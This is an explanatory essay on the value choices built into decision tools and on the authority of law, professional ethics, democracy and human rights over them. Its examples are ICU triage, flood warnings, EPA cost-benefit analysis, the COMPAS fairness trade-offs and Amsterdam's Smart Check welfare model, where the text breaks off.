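# Law, professional ethics, democracy and human rights where technical decision tools cannot settle a moral question

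## What decision tools do, and the four systems outside them

A decision tool is any formal method that turns information into a recommendation or a decision. Examples include the score a bank computes before it grants a loan, the cost-benefit analysis behind a new motorway, the rule by which a club counts votes, and the AI model that ranks job applications. Governments, hospitals and firms use such tools because people who judge case by case are slow and inconsistent, while a tool applies one standard to everybody. But somebody chose that standard, and the people who live with the results can ask whether it was a good choice and whether that person had any right to make it. Societies have mostly answered these questions from outside the tool, through law, professional ethics, democratic authority and human rights.

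Some decision tools are factual, meaning that they make a claim about the world that later events or a better instrument can show to be false. A bathroom scale measures a weight, a weather forecast gives the chance of rain tomorrow, and a hospital risk score predicts how likely a patient is to die within a month. Other tools are procedural, meaning that they produce a choice or a course of action by following fixed steps. Five friends who pick a restaurant by majority are using a voting rule, and a pilot follows a checklist before take-off. A satnav is an optimiser, which searches for the option that scores highest on some measure, such as speed. A jury uses structured deliberation, hearing both sides and discussing the case before it decides. Many products are both factual and procedural. A satnav, for example, predicts the traffic before it picks a route, but shows the driver only the route.

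A value input is a choice within a decision tool that evidence alone cannot settle, such as the goal, a weight or a cut-off. For example, a driver tells a satnav to find the fastest route or to avoid tolls, and traffic data cannot determine which she should prefer. Factual tools also have value inputs, because someone must decide which outcome a risk score predicts and how high the risk must be before a hospital acts.

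### Three questions about one bed

Almost any decision that a tool supports contains three questions, which are easy to run together:

1. What is the case?
2. Which option is best by a given standard?
3. Who may choose the standard and bind others to it?

*Who gets the last bed in the intensive care unit* (Scully, Goldberg and Sade, 2025) describes an imagined hospital case that helps to distinguish them. Dr Goodwill, who runs both the operating schedule and the surgical intensive care unit (ICU), has one free bed and two cancer patients who need it. Lucille Webster is 70 and frail and must have a lung removed. Her son, a surgeon, has cleared a week to be with her. Luis Suarez is 55, has a weak heart and speaks little English. His cancer was diagnosed late because he had no insurance and no paid sick leave. Both patients have a good chance of a cure, and both are nearing the end of the recommended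 window for surgery. Working from the same case notes, Scully argues that Webster should have the bed, and Goldberg argues that Suarez should.

Scully and Goldberg disagree partly about facts. Scully cites research on cancelled operations and expects an elderly woman to suffer more from a postponement. Goldberg expects Suarez to lose more, because a new date costs his family money and the language barrier makes a missed appointment more likely. Good data could show one of these predictions to be wrong, so a factual tool is appropriate for this part of the disagreement.

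Even with perfect predictions, Dr Goodwill would still have to choose a rule for allocating the bed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flawless tool predicts delay would lower Webster's chance of survival by four percentage points and Suarez's by three, and that Webster can expect 12 more years if she survives and Suarez 24. A hospital that wants the fewest expected deaths gives the bed to Webster. A hospital that wants to save the most years of life gives it to Suarez, because he would lose 0.03 × 24 = 0.72 expected years from delay and Webster would lose 0.04 × 12 = 0.48. A hospital that thinks the two have equal claims can toss a coin, which Sade, closing the debate, lists among Goodwill's options. All three hospitals accept the same facts and differ only in the rule they apply.

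The same gap appears in the medical literature. *Clinical characteristics and outcome of very old (≥90 years) critically ill patients* reports that a group of very old patients survived intensive care after surgery, which makes age alone a poor reason to refuse a bed. It does not settle how much a good prognosis should count in deciding who is admitted. According to *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care*, Canadian pandemic protocols rest mainly on getting the most benefit from the beds and treating patients equally, two values that can favor different patients. A systematic review, *Setting Up a Just and Fair ICU Triage Process during a Pandemic*, found disagreement over which principle should govern.

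In the imagined hospital, Goodwill may pick the rule because of the posts she holds. Even if Goldberg is right that Suarez should have the bed, Suarez's surgeon can't admit him on that basis. Others above a doctor like Goodwill may also have a say. During the pandemic, Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare issued a guideline for extraordinary shortages that essentially prioritized patients with the greatest chance of long-term survival. *Frailty and comorbidity in COVID-19 patients with and without ICU admission restrictions* notes that front-line doctors nonetheless felt significant ethical pressure when they chose between patients.

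*Evaluation of score-based tertiary triage policies during the COVID-19 pandemic* compared ten policies in a simulation built on real patient records. A policy based on SAPS II, a standard score for how ill an intensive-care patient is, cut ICU mortality by up to 18 percentage points. It did so by taking beds from patients already under treatment and giving them to new patients with better prospects, which German triage law prohibited at the time.

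In December 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court told lawmakers to protect disabled people from discrimination if hospitals ran short of resources, according to Reuters' *German court rules that the disabled must get fair triage treatment* (2021). The federal parliament then wrote a triage rule, but the same court struck it down in 2025 for infringing health workers' freedom of occupation, as the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) records. The constitution may in principle allow such an interference with doctors' freedom, according to a briefing by the law firm Heuking, *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025). The briefing says the rule failed because the federal level had no power to legislate on the matter, a defect that a more accurate triage score would not have fixed.

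### Correct answers and authoritative ones

Authority, in the practical sense, is the standing to make a decision that others have reason to accept even when they think it mistaken. Philosophers distinguish it from theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something rather than to do something. A good doctor has theoretical authority about what is wrong with a patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that, on the common view, the reason a practical authority gives people to act depends on who issued the directive and not on its content. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour binds even a driver who is sure that 60 would be safe.

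The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know better than others what should be done may therefore rule them. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he grants that some people do know better, but objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He points out that even a doctor's right to treat someone comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's expertise. A decision can also have authority when it is wrong. The verdict of a properly conducted trial binds a jailer who privately thinks the jury made a mistake, and a jailer who frees everyone he believes innocent seems to act immorally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, in which a financial adviser gives instructions that would make her client better off. A client who ignores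 them may be foolish, but he isn't accountable to the adviser.

A decision tool's output is at best advice. It may be an excellent reason to believe that Suarez stands to lose more years than Webster, or that he is the right choice if years are what count. But the hospital's staff have a duty to act on it only if a person or body with the standing to do so has adopted the rule, and the duty then comes from that person or body. The same limit applies to procedural tools such as voting, even though a vote is itself a way of deciding. A voting rule binds only where the group already has some claim to decide the matter, so the people at a bus stop can't acquire your umbrella by majority vote.

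An institution's authority does depend partly on its accuracy, though. Estlund asks why, if only fairness mattered in an election, we shouldn't flip a coin, which is just as fair and much cheaper. He answers that democratic procedures bind people partly because they tend to do better than chance, and that a court that convicted at random would have little authority over anyone. A tool that improves an institution's judgement may well strengthen its authority, but that authority still belongs to the institution.

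Power is legitimate when its holders can justify to the people subject to it how they gained it and how they use it. Social scientists who follow Max Weber instead use "legitimacy" to mean the belief of the governed that their rulers have a right to rule (*Political Legitimacy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010). By that definition, good public relations could make a hospital's triage policy more legitimate, so the first definition is more useful here. Legitimacy also differs from justice, and John Rawls held that political institutions could be legitimate but unjust.

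Firms as well as states can hold this kind of power. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) argues that people who exercise power over others must justify what they use it for, how they use it, and why they are the right people to use it. His example is contact tracing in the COVID-19 pandemic. Contact-tracing apps depended on a Bluetooth protocol from Apple and Google, and the companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not support human contact tracers. Lazar thinks the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic states, even if the companies weighed privacy against public health correctly.

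### Four sources of binding norms

An external normative system is a body of norms whose authority comes from outside the decision tool. When someone asks by what right a standard applies to them, the answer usually comes from one of four such systems: law, professional ethics, democracy or human rights.

| System | Source of its authority | Whom it binds | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
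| Law | Enactment or judgment by a body with recognised power to make law | Everyone in the jurisdiction, including hospitals and officials | Courts can annul the decision, award damages or punish |
| Professional ethics | A profession's commitments to the people it serves, usually in a code | Members of the profession, whatever their employer wants | Professional bodies can censure, suspend or expel |
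| Democratic authority | The equal say of a community's members in making its common rules | All members, including those who lost the vote | Voters can remove officials; a decision taken without a mandate lacks standing |
| Human rights | The status of every person, which treaties and constitutions put into words | States above all, including elected majorities | Courts can refuse to apply a rule or order the state to change it |

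The rows overlap. A constitution is law, and a parliament acts mostly by passing statutes. They are still worth separating because each can be absent where another is present. A dictator's decree may be valid law in his country without democratic authority, and a doctor may break her profession's code without breaking any statute. The systems also differ in whom they bind. A medical code binds the doctor who reads a risk score, but does not itself bind the software firm that built it.

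Courts can also rely on rights to block a rule that a legislature has left in place. ACA-Europe (2025), an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, reports an August 2025 Czech case about a register that was automatically open to the public. The Czech Supreme Court held that the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights barred the state from applying the national duty to register data until the legislature brought the law into line.

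### The case for relying on the tool alone

There is a serious argument that all four systems are stopgaps. Legislators write blunt general rules because they can't trust every official to judge each case well. Professions have codes because clients can't check an expert's work, and rights protect people from majorities that panic. On this view, a tool that judged every case better would remove the reason for these systems, and keeping them would mean accepting worse decisions for the sake of form. Someone who holds this view can accept that tools contain value inputs and still argue that some inputs are better than others, and that a good enough tool, perhaps an AI system that reasons well about ethics, would find the better ones.

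The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives the best theoretical support for this, perhaps unintentionally. On his "service conception", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by working things out for yourself. It is not obvious why only a person or a parliament could pass that test. Raz could answer Darwall's apparent counterexample of a financial adviser by saying that people are free not to pursue wealth, so the adviser is only making recommendations. A hospital is not similarly free to be indifferent to which of its patients die. Raz also exempts matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as choosing one's friends, but rationing beds does not seem to be such a matter.

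The economist Bryan Caplan put the point more bluntly in an exchange with Estlund. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he wrote that "because I know best", if true, is a much more satisfactory ground for rule than "because there are more of us". Estlund's objection to rule by experts relies on the fact that reasonable people can doubt who the experts are, and a tool with a long and public record of success might leave less room for such doubt. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) partly concede the principle. They ask who should set the norms that AI systems follow, and hold that certainty about the right answer would itself justify imposing it. On their account, democratic procedures fill the gap left by uncertainty.

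The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no identifiable group of people had shown the knowledge and virtue needed to govern a whole society as its guardians. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) rejects the idea that superior capability alone confers a right to govern, but allows that a superintelligent system might appear to meet the knowledge requirement. Defenders of the outside systems would then need an argument against guardians that does not depend on human ignorance.

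The outside systems can also lead to deaths. If the German simulation is even roughly right, a rule against reassigning beds could increase deaths in intensive care during a severe enough shortage. Anyone who defends such a rule on the basis of law, professional conscience, a vote or a right owes an explanation to the patients still waiting for a bed.

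## Where values enter a calculation

The claim that tools leave a moral question over rests on an old point about logic. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that moral writers describe how things are and then, without explanation, start writing about how things ought to be. He thought a writer who makes that move owes the reader a reason for it. Applied to a decision tool, the argument goes like this:

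1. A recommendation is a claim about what somebody ought to do.
2. Data and predictions are claims about what was, is or will be the case.
3. Claims about what is the case never entail, on their own, a claim about what anyone ought to do.
4. So a recommendation needs at least one further premise, about what is good, required or permitted.
5. The data can't supply that premise, so somebody who designed, bought or used the tool must have supplied it, knowingly or not.

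The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which some philosophers reject. John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars", it follows that Jones ought to pay. The usual reply is that this follows only for people who already accept the rule that promises bind. Decision tools often rely on a similar unstated premise. A nurse working under a protocol may read a score of 80 as simply meaning "admit", but only because the protocol contains a rule about what to do with an 80.

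The argument doesn't show that values are a matter of taste, or that facts can't change anyone's moral views. Someone who believes in objective moral truths can accept every step and add that the missing premise is one of those truths.

### Five value inputs and a flood

Suppose a riverside town buys a system that forecasts floods and recommends when to evacuate. Somebody has to choose its goal, and minimising deaths is different from minimising damage if the warehouses are worth more than the caravan park. Somebody also has to choose the options it compares, because a system that compares only "evacuate" and "stay" will never recommend moving the caravans uphill. The system needs weights, such as how many days of lost trade are as bad as one broken leg, and a cut-off for how likely a flood must be before the sirens sound. Somebody also has to decide whose losses count, because opening a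 sluice might spare the town but flood the fields of a village downstream.

A short formula captures the cut-off. Let p be the probability of a flood. If the mayor evacuates and the river stays down, the town bears the cost of a false alarm, C_false. If she waits and the flood comes, the town bears the cost of a miss, C_miss, which is the extra harm compared with having evacuated. Treat correct decisions as costing nothing. Evacuating then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_miss, so evacuating is the cheaper choice when

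(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_false to both sides and dividing by C_false + C_miss gives the rule. Act if

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose the forecast is a 30 percent chance of a flood. A mayor who thinks a needless evacuation and a missed flood are equally bad has a cut-off of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, so she does not evacuate the town. A mayor who thinks a missed flood is four times as bad has a cut-off of 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so she does. Both use the same river gauges and forecast, and both do the arithmetic correctly.

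Institutions also differ in which errors they tolerate. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, contrasts emergency rooms with courts. An emergency room accepts many false positives (people wrongly flagged) so that it misses few heart attacks, while a court lets some guilty people go so that it convicts few innocent ones. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read literally, as meaning that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, his maxim sets the cut-off for conviction at a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 0.91.

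The formula itself contains value judgments. It minimises expected cost, so it treats a sure loss of 10 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 as equally bad, but a town that could not survive the larger loss might reasonably consider the gamble worse. It also adds everybody's costs together, so the answer is the same whether false alarms are spread around or always fall on one street. This is one reason people have developed measures of fairness.

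Better forecasts make the cut-off matter less. If the system nearly always gave a probability close to 0 or 1, the two mayors would rarely disagree. But few tools are that good, and the cases people argue about tend to have probabilities in the middle.

### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments, which implies that forecasters can't leave them all to the mayor. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, they have to decide when it is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Rudner's argument is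 roughly the cut-off rule applied to belief.

Douglas thinks the problem starts earlier, with the data. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, kept a fourth as a control, and after two years examined slides of their livers for tumors. Over the next fourteen years, three other teams looked at the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. A pathologist has to decide whether a doubtful slide shows cancer. Too many false negatives make dioxin look safer than it is and lead to weak rules, while too many false positives lead to needless ones. Douglas reports that an industry-sponsored re-reading from 1990 helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

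Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and let the people who act on it judge how serious a mistake would be. This seems right as far as it goes, since one finding may inform many decisions and no single standard of proof will suit them all. If a forecaster announces a 30 percent chance of a flood, a hospital and a golf club can react differently, whereas announcing only "flood" or "no flood" makes the decision for both.

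Rudner had anticipated the objection that scientists can avoid value judgements by reporting only probabilities. He argued that to report a probability, a scientist must first accept that the estimate is good enough, which is another judgement about tolerable error. Douglas agrees that estimates of uncertainty only push the value judgement back a level. It's not clear that this argument works, because a forecaster can be 30 percent confident of a flood without also accepting a second hypothesis, that 30 percent is the correct figure.

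Her practical objection is harder to answer. Studies of causes of death often rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows exactly how unreliable. A researcher can't carry an unknown error rate through to the final result. The pathologists could have put a probability on each slide, but somebody would still have had to decide what counts as a tumor. Making a tool report probabilities instead of labels is therefore good advice, but the probabilities will still reflect some value judgments.

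Douglas allows values to help decide how much evidence to require, but not to replace evidence. An official who worries about overregulation can ask for stronger proof that dioxin is harmful, but she can't call a slide clean because she wants it to be.

Sometimes researchers cannot get the evidence that would settle a question. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term "trans-science" for questions that one can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was the effect of very low doses of radiation, which is so small that a direct experiment would need billions of mice. Researchers can extrapolate from higher doses, but only by making an assumption about the shape of the dose-response curve. Douglas notes that toxicologists similarly dispute whether some carcinogens have a dose below which they do no harm. If an agency refuses to count low-dose harm until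 someone proves it, the agency is in effect assuming that there is none.

### Putting a price on a small risk

Cost-benefit analysis brings most of these choices together in one table. An analyst lists what a policy would change, converts the gains and losses into money where possible, and subtracts the losses from the gains. McCabe (2026), who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under President Obama, recounts the history of the American version in *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*. In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies, as far as the law allowed, to regulate only where the benefits to society outweighed the costs. A 1993 order by President Clinton, which still governs the practice, tells agencies to pick the approach with the greatest net benefit unless a statute requires otherwise, so in this case a president chose the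 goal.

Most of the benefit of clean-air rules comes from deaths avoided, and the analyst has to put a price on them. The usual one is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the research organisation Resources for the Future, gives an example. If people will pay $10 on average to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, the VSL is $10 × 100,000, or $1 million. Together, 100,000 such people would pay $1 million for a change that prevents one death among them on average, but none of them has named a price for which they would agree to die.

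Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, from purchases of safer cars and bicycle helmets, and from surveys. *A Tale of the Tails* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2024) reports that US agencies mostly use an average of $10 million to $12 million. In the paper's labor-market estimates, the VSL varies with age much as income does, rising from $6.1 million at 18 to a peak of $14.3 million at 46, then falling to $9.4 million at 62.

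The extra pay workers accept for a risky job is a fact that economists can measure, well or badly. Applying that figure to risks that a power plant imposes on its neighbors is a further step, and using one average for everybody is another. An agency that strictly followed the estimates by age would value a 46-year-old's life at more than twice an 18-year-old's. Kniesner and Viscusi prefer one value for all ages in most contexts and call this the equitable approach, which is a moral reason rather than a statistical one.

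### The price of an older life

The EPA once tried a lower value for older people when it analysed Clear Skies, a plan from the early 2000s to cut power-plant pollution. One estimate valued every life at $6.1 million and totalled $93 billion. Another valued people over 70 at $2.3 million and younger people at $3.7 million, and totalled $11 billion. People focused on the age adjustment, but it can't explain most of the gap, since cutting the value of every life from $6.1 million to $2.3 million would shrink the total by a factor of less than three.

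Opponents called the EPA's age-adjusted analysis the "senior death discount". The Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* describes a small protest in Westwood where some demonstrators wore stickers advertising their 37 percent discount. By early May 2003, EPA head Christie Whitman had given in. Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003) quotes her as announcing, "EPA will not, I repeat, not, use age-adjusted analysis in decision making."

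Some economists thought the protesters had misunderstood. An article from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, complained that non-economists conflate moral value with economic value. That defence is weaker because the EPA was using the number to judge a policy that would affect who lived, rather than leaving it in an economics journal.

The economists Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten defended the discount with a story about a town that has to choose between rescuing seniors and toddlers. Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* replied that a real fire chief would have enough pumps for both. That reply disputes the options in the story but doesn't address what to do when there aren't enough pumps. In 2004, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more careful case that a policy that counts years of life may treat people equally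 over their whole lives, because saving a young person usually saves more years and everyone who is old has been young.

The value of a statistical life year (VSLY) makes that idea precise. It spreads the VSL over a person's remaining years, L, at a discount rate r:

VSLY = r × VSL / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $12 million for someone with 40 years left, a discount rate of 3 percent makes each year worth about $519,000. At that rate, the life of someone with ten years left is valued at about $4.4 million, rather than the full $12 million she would be assigned if every life counted equally. The hospital with one free bed faced the same choice between counting lives and counting years, as do health services when they set a maximum price for a year of healthy life.

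The evidence doesn't clearly favor a lower value for older people. Kniesner and Viscusi report that the estimated value of a year of life is higher at 62 than at 39, and that there are no reliable estimates based on behavior for people much older than 62. They would use the value of a statistical life year only for policies that extend life very briefly, such as providing a drug for the terminally ill. For children, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed in 2023 to double the value of a statistical life.

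### Leaving the benefits blank

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary* (2026), written for a rule on gas turbines, gives the reasons. The agency argues that its past estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". Nobody knows exactly how many deaths follow from a given concentration, how to value them or what discount rate to use. Some estimates also used a national average for each ton of pollution, although the harm depends on the weather and on who lives nearby. The agency will keep counting tons, but it will not put a dollar value on their effects until it is confident enough to do so.

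It kept the dollar figures for industry, estimating that the turbine rule would save companies between $33.8 million and $87.0 million over eight years at a 3 percent discount rate. The rule is fairly small, with a net change in nitrogen oxides of less than 300 tons in any year to 2032, so the precedent probably matters more.

A health benefit with no dollar value adds nothing to a total in dollars, though officials can still consider it. Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution* (2026) quotes a spokeswoman as saying, "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact." In principle this is correct, because Clinton's order tells agencies to consider benefits that are hard to quantify, and an official could read about asthma and give it great weight. But in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers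 the costs and benefits* (2026), the environmental law scholar Richard Revesz says that benefits are easier to ignore when only the costs have a number.

"Confident enough" is a standard of proof, so this is a case of inductive risk. The benefits might be so much less certain than the costs that they fail a standard the costs pass. Otherwise, the agency is asking for more proof of benefits than of costs, and it must think overstating benefits is the worse mistake. The discount rates suggest the second explanation. The EPA lists them among the uncertainties that rule out pricing the benefits, but then applies rates of 3 and 7 percent to the costs. Critics point out this inconsistency in Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026).

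Resources for the Future, whose economists do this kind of analysis, adds that the EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades and that several scientific panels had reviewed and supported its methods. Joseph Goffman, who ran the agency's air office under President Biden, suggested to Bloomberg's Zahra Hirji, in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*, that the agency publish a range if the numbers are uncertain. That is close to Jeffrey's advice to scientists. The EPA's complaint about false precision is a good reason to stop publishing single figures, but it doesn't justify publishing no estimates at all.

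The EPA has a stronger case when the air is already fairly clean. It asks whether to count benefits below the national air-quality standards in the same way as benefits above them. Resources for the Future answer that the standard is a policy choice, not a line below which air is harmless, and that nearly all the experts the EPA has consulted see no safe threshold. They also report that the relationship between concentration and harm is less certain at low concentrations. Weinberg might have recognised this problem from his work on very low doses of radiation, but the evidence on these particles is far better than what he had, because millions of people have breathed them for decades.

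The EPA has also changed its position on whose losses count. Filters that catch mercury also catch soot, and much of the health benefit of a mercury rule comes from reducing soot. According to National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026), the agency compared costs mainly with the benefits of reducing the targeted pollutants in 2020, relied partly on the wider benefits in 2023 and 2024, and said in 2026 that the wider benefits should not drive the analysis. There is a legal argument for the narrow view, since Congress wrote that part of the statute to deal with toxic pollutants and not soot, but a person who avoids a heart attack benefits just as much whichever pollutant the rule was meant to reduce.

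These choices can reverse the result of a calculation. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* models the repeal of greenhouse-gas standards for power plants and finds that the lost health benefits alone are worth more than double the savings the EPA estimated. The repeal therefore looks like a gain if the calculation leaves out health benefits, but a large loss if it includes them at the paper's estimate.

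### For and against pricing

Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal rules from 2009 to 2012, is probably the best-known defender of cost-benefit analysis. He argues in *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018) that every regulator puts a price on risk, because no rule removes all of it and the regulator has to stop somewhere. The price doesn't have to be exact, but if nobody writes it down, it will vary for no good reason. Suppose one agency spends $50 million for each death it prevents, while another rejects a measure that would cost $1 million per death prevented. Moving money from the first agency to the second would prevent 50 deaths for each one it allowed.

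He also thinks that people react to vivid dangers and overlook less noticeable harms, such as higher prices or new risks. A small example in the turbine analysis is the ammonia released by catalysts that remove nitrogen oxides. EPA staff estimate that the catalysts release about 0.1 tons of ammonia for every ton of nitrogen oxides they remove, and ammonia helps form fine particles. An analyst who has to list every effect is more likely to notice the ammonia than someone campaigning against smog.

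In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argue that prices based on the risks people accept for themselves are the wrong measure of risks imposed on others. Someone who buys a safer car is choosing her own risk, but a child with asthma who lives beside a power plant is not, and the extra pay a roofer accepts doesn't show what the plant's owner owes that child. What people will pay also depends on how much money they have. Discounting gives future deaths less weight, so that at 7 percent a year, about thirty deaths fifty years from now count for as much as one today. The total does not show who gains and who loses, and in practice a benefit without a price tends to count for nothing.

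Sunstein partly answers the objection about ability to pay. Agencies use one average value for all lives, so a poor person's life counts for as much as a rich person's. When people pay for their own protection, as with drinking water, a rule that makes them buy more safety than they want may not help them. He accepts that this second argument is less persuasive when one group pays and another benefits, as is normal with air pollution.

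The two EPA episodes give some support to each side. Older Americans could protest against the discount only because the agency had published it. If officials had quietly given less weight to old people's lives, there would have been no figure to protest, which favors Sunstein. But the protesters objected to basing the answer on surveys at all, not to the quality of the surveys, and they won. That is closer to Ackerman and Heinzerling's view. As for the blank column, Sunstein could say that pollution became easier to excuse once the prices were gone. Ackerman and Heinzerling could answer that an agency that has to justify protecting children's lungs in dollars will struggle to do so once someone removes the dollar figures.

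They would rather have laws that set a health goal directly, as part of the Clean Air Act does. In 2026 a federal appeals court refused to let the EPA abandon a stricter limit on fine particles, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump EPA Bid to Abandon Biden Soot Pollution Rule*. The judges held that the agency could not consider costs because the Act tells it to base these standards on public health, which means Congress had given industry's costs no weight in that decision.

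## Conflicting measures of fairness and the Amsterdam welfare model

Measures of fairness compare a tool's results between groups. They can show, for example, that a flood siren's false alarms always wake the same street. Researchers have proposed dozens of these measures, and some of the most natural ones conflict with each other.

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, examined the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that among those who didn't reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. The data also supported the reply from Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of high-scoring black and white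 defendants went on to reoffend.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how this could happen. Four quantities describe how a tool that flags people performs on a group:

- The base rate (b) is the share of the group that has the property the tool tries to predict, such as going on to reoffend.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of flagged people who don't have the property.
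- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the property whom the tool flags.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the property whom the tool flags anyway.

An identity connects them:

FPR = [b / (1 − b)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR

The conflict between the measures follows from arithmetic. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, 400 of whom will reoffend, and a tool flags 300 of those 400. If a quarter of all its flags are wrong, it also flags 100 of the 600 people who won't reoffend, so its false positive rate is 100/600, or about 17 percent. Now suppose that in a second group of 1,000, 600 will reoffend. If the tool catches the same share of reoffenders and its flags are just as reliable, it flags 450 people rightly and 150 wrongly. Only 400 people in this group won't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 150/400, or 37.5 percent.

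In the Broward County data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. At those base rates, a tool with equal false discovery rates and equal true positive rates would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. A designer can equalise the false positive rates only by letting one of the other two rates differ between the groups. In the invented example, if the designer lowered the second group's false positive rate to 17 percent and kept the flags equally reliable, the tool would flag only a third of that group's reoffenders, compared with three-quarters in the first group.

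Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a flag. They set three conditions:

1. Scores are calibrated within each group, so that of the people who score 30 percent, 30 percent have the property, whichever group they belong to.
2. People who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
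3. People who don't have it also get the same average score in both groups.

A few lines of algebra show why these conflict. Let y be the average score of people who have the property and x the average score of people who don't. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

b × y + (1 − b) × x = b

This rearranges to x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b). Conditions 2 and 3 make the left side the same for both groups, so the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is when y = 1 and x = 0, meaning the tool predicts perfectly.

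Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates. Their proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so it applies to a panel of judges as much as to software.

One could object to the result by denying that every measure is a measure of fairness. Suppose a tool calculates everyone's exact risk and flags anybody above 50 percent. Everyone in one group has a risk of 60 percent and everyone in the other 10 percent. The tool flags the whole first group, including the 40 percent who would have done nothing wrong, and nobody in the second. The false positive rates are 100 percent and zero, although the scores are as accurate as they could be and everyone faces the same cut-off. Someone who thinks this is fair won't object to unequal false positive rates as such. But Kleinberg and colleagues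 point out that people wrongly given higher scores have done nothing to warrant them, and an innocent member of the first group could reasonably complain that the tool flagged her because of what people like her tend to do. The algebra can't settle this disagreement about fairness, which Chouldechova calls "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### Smart Check and the measure Amsterdam chose

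Amsterdam faced this choice when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The city started designing it in 2019, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. At the time, caseworkers read every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that in such cases the city had "wrongly harassed people".

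The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a real problem. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups, especially because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had shown the harm a biased fraud algorithm could do. In one document, it projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The data scientists trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features of an application, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the team tried to avoid features such as postcodes that could stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. Smart Check scored each application and labelled it "investigation-worthy" if it scored above 0.56. The label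 did not decide anyone's benefits. According to *Researchworthiness*, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision.

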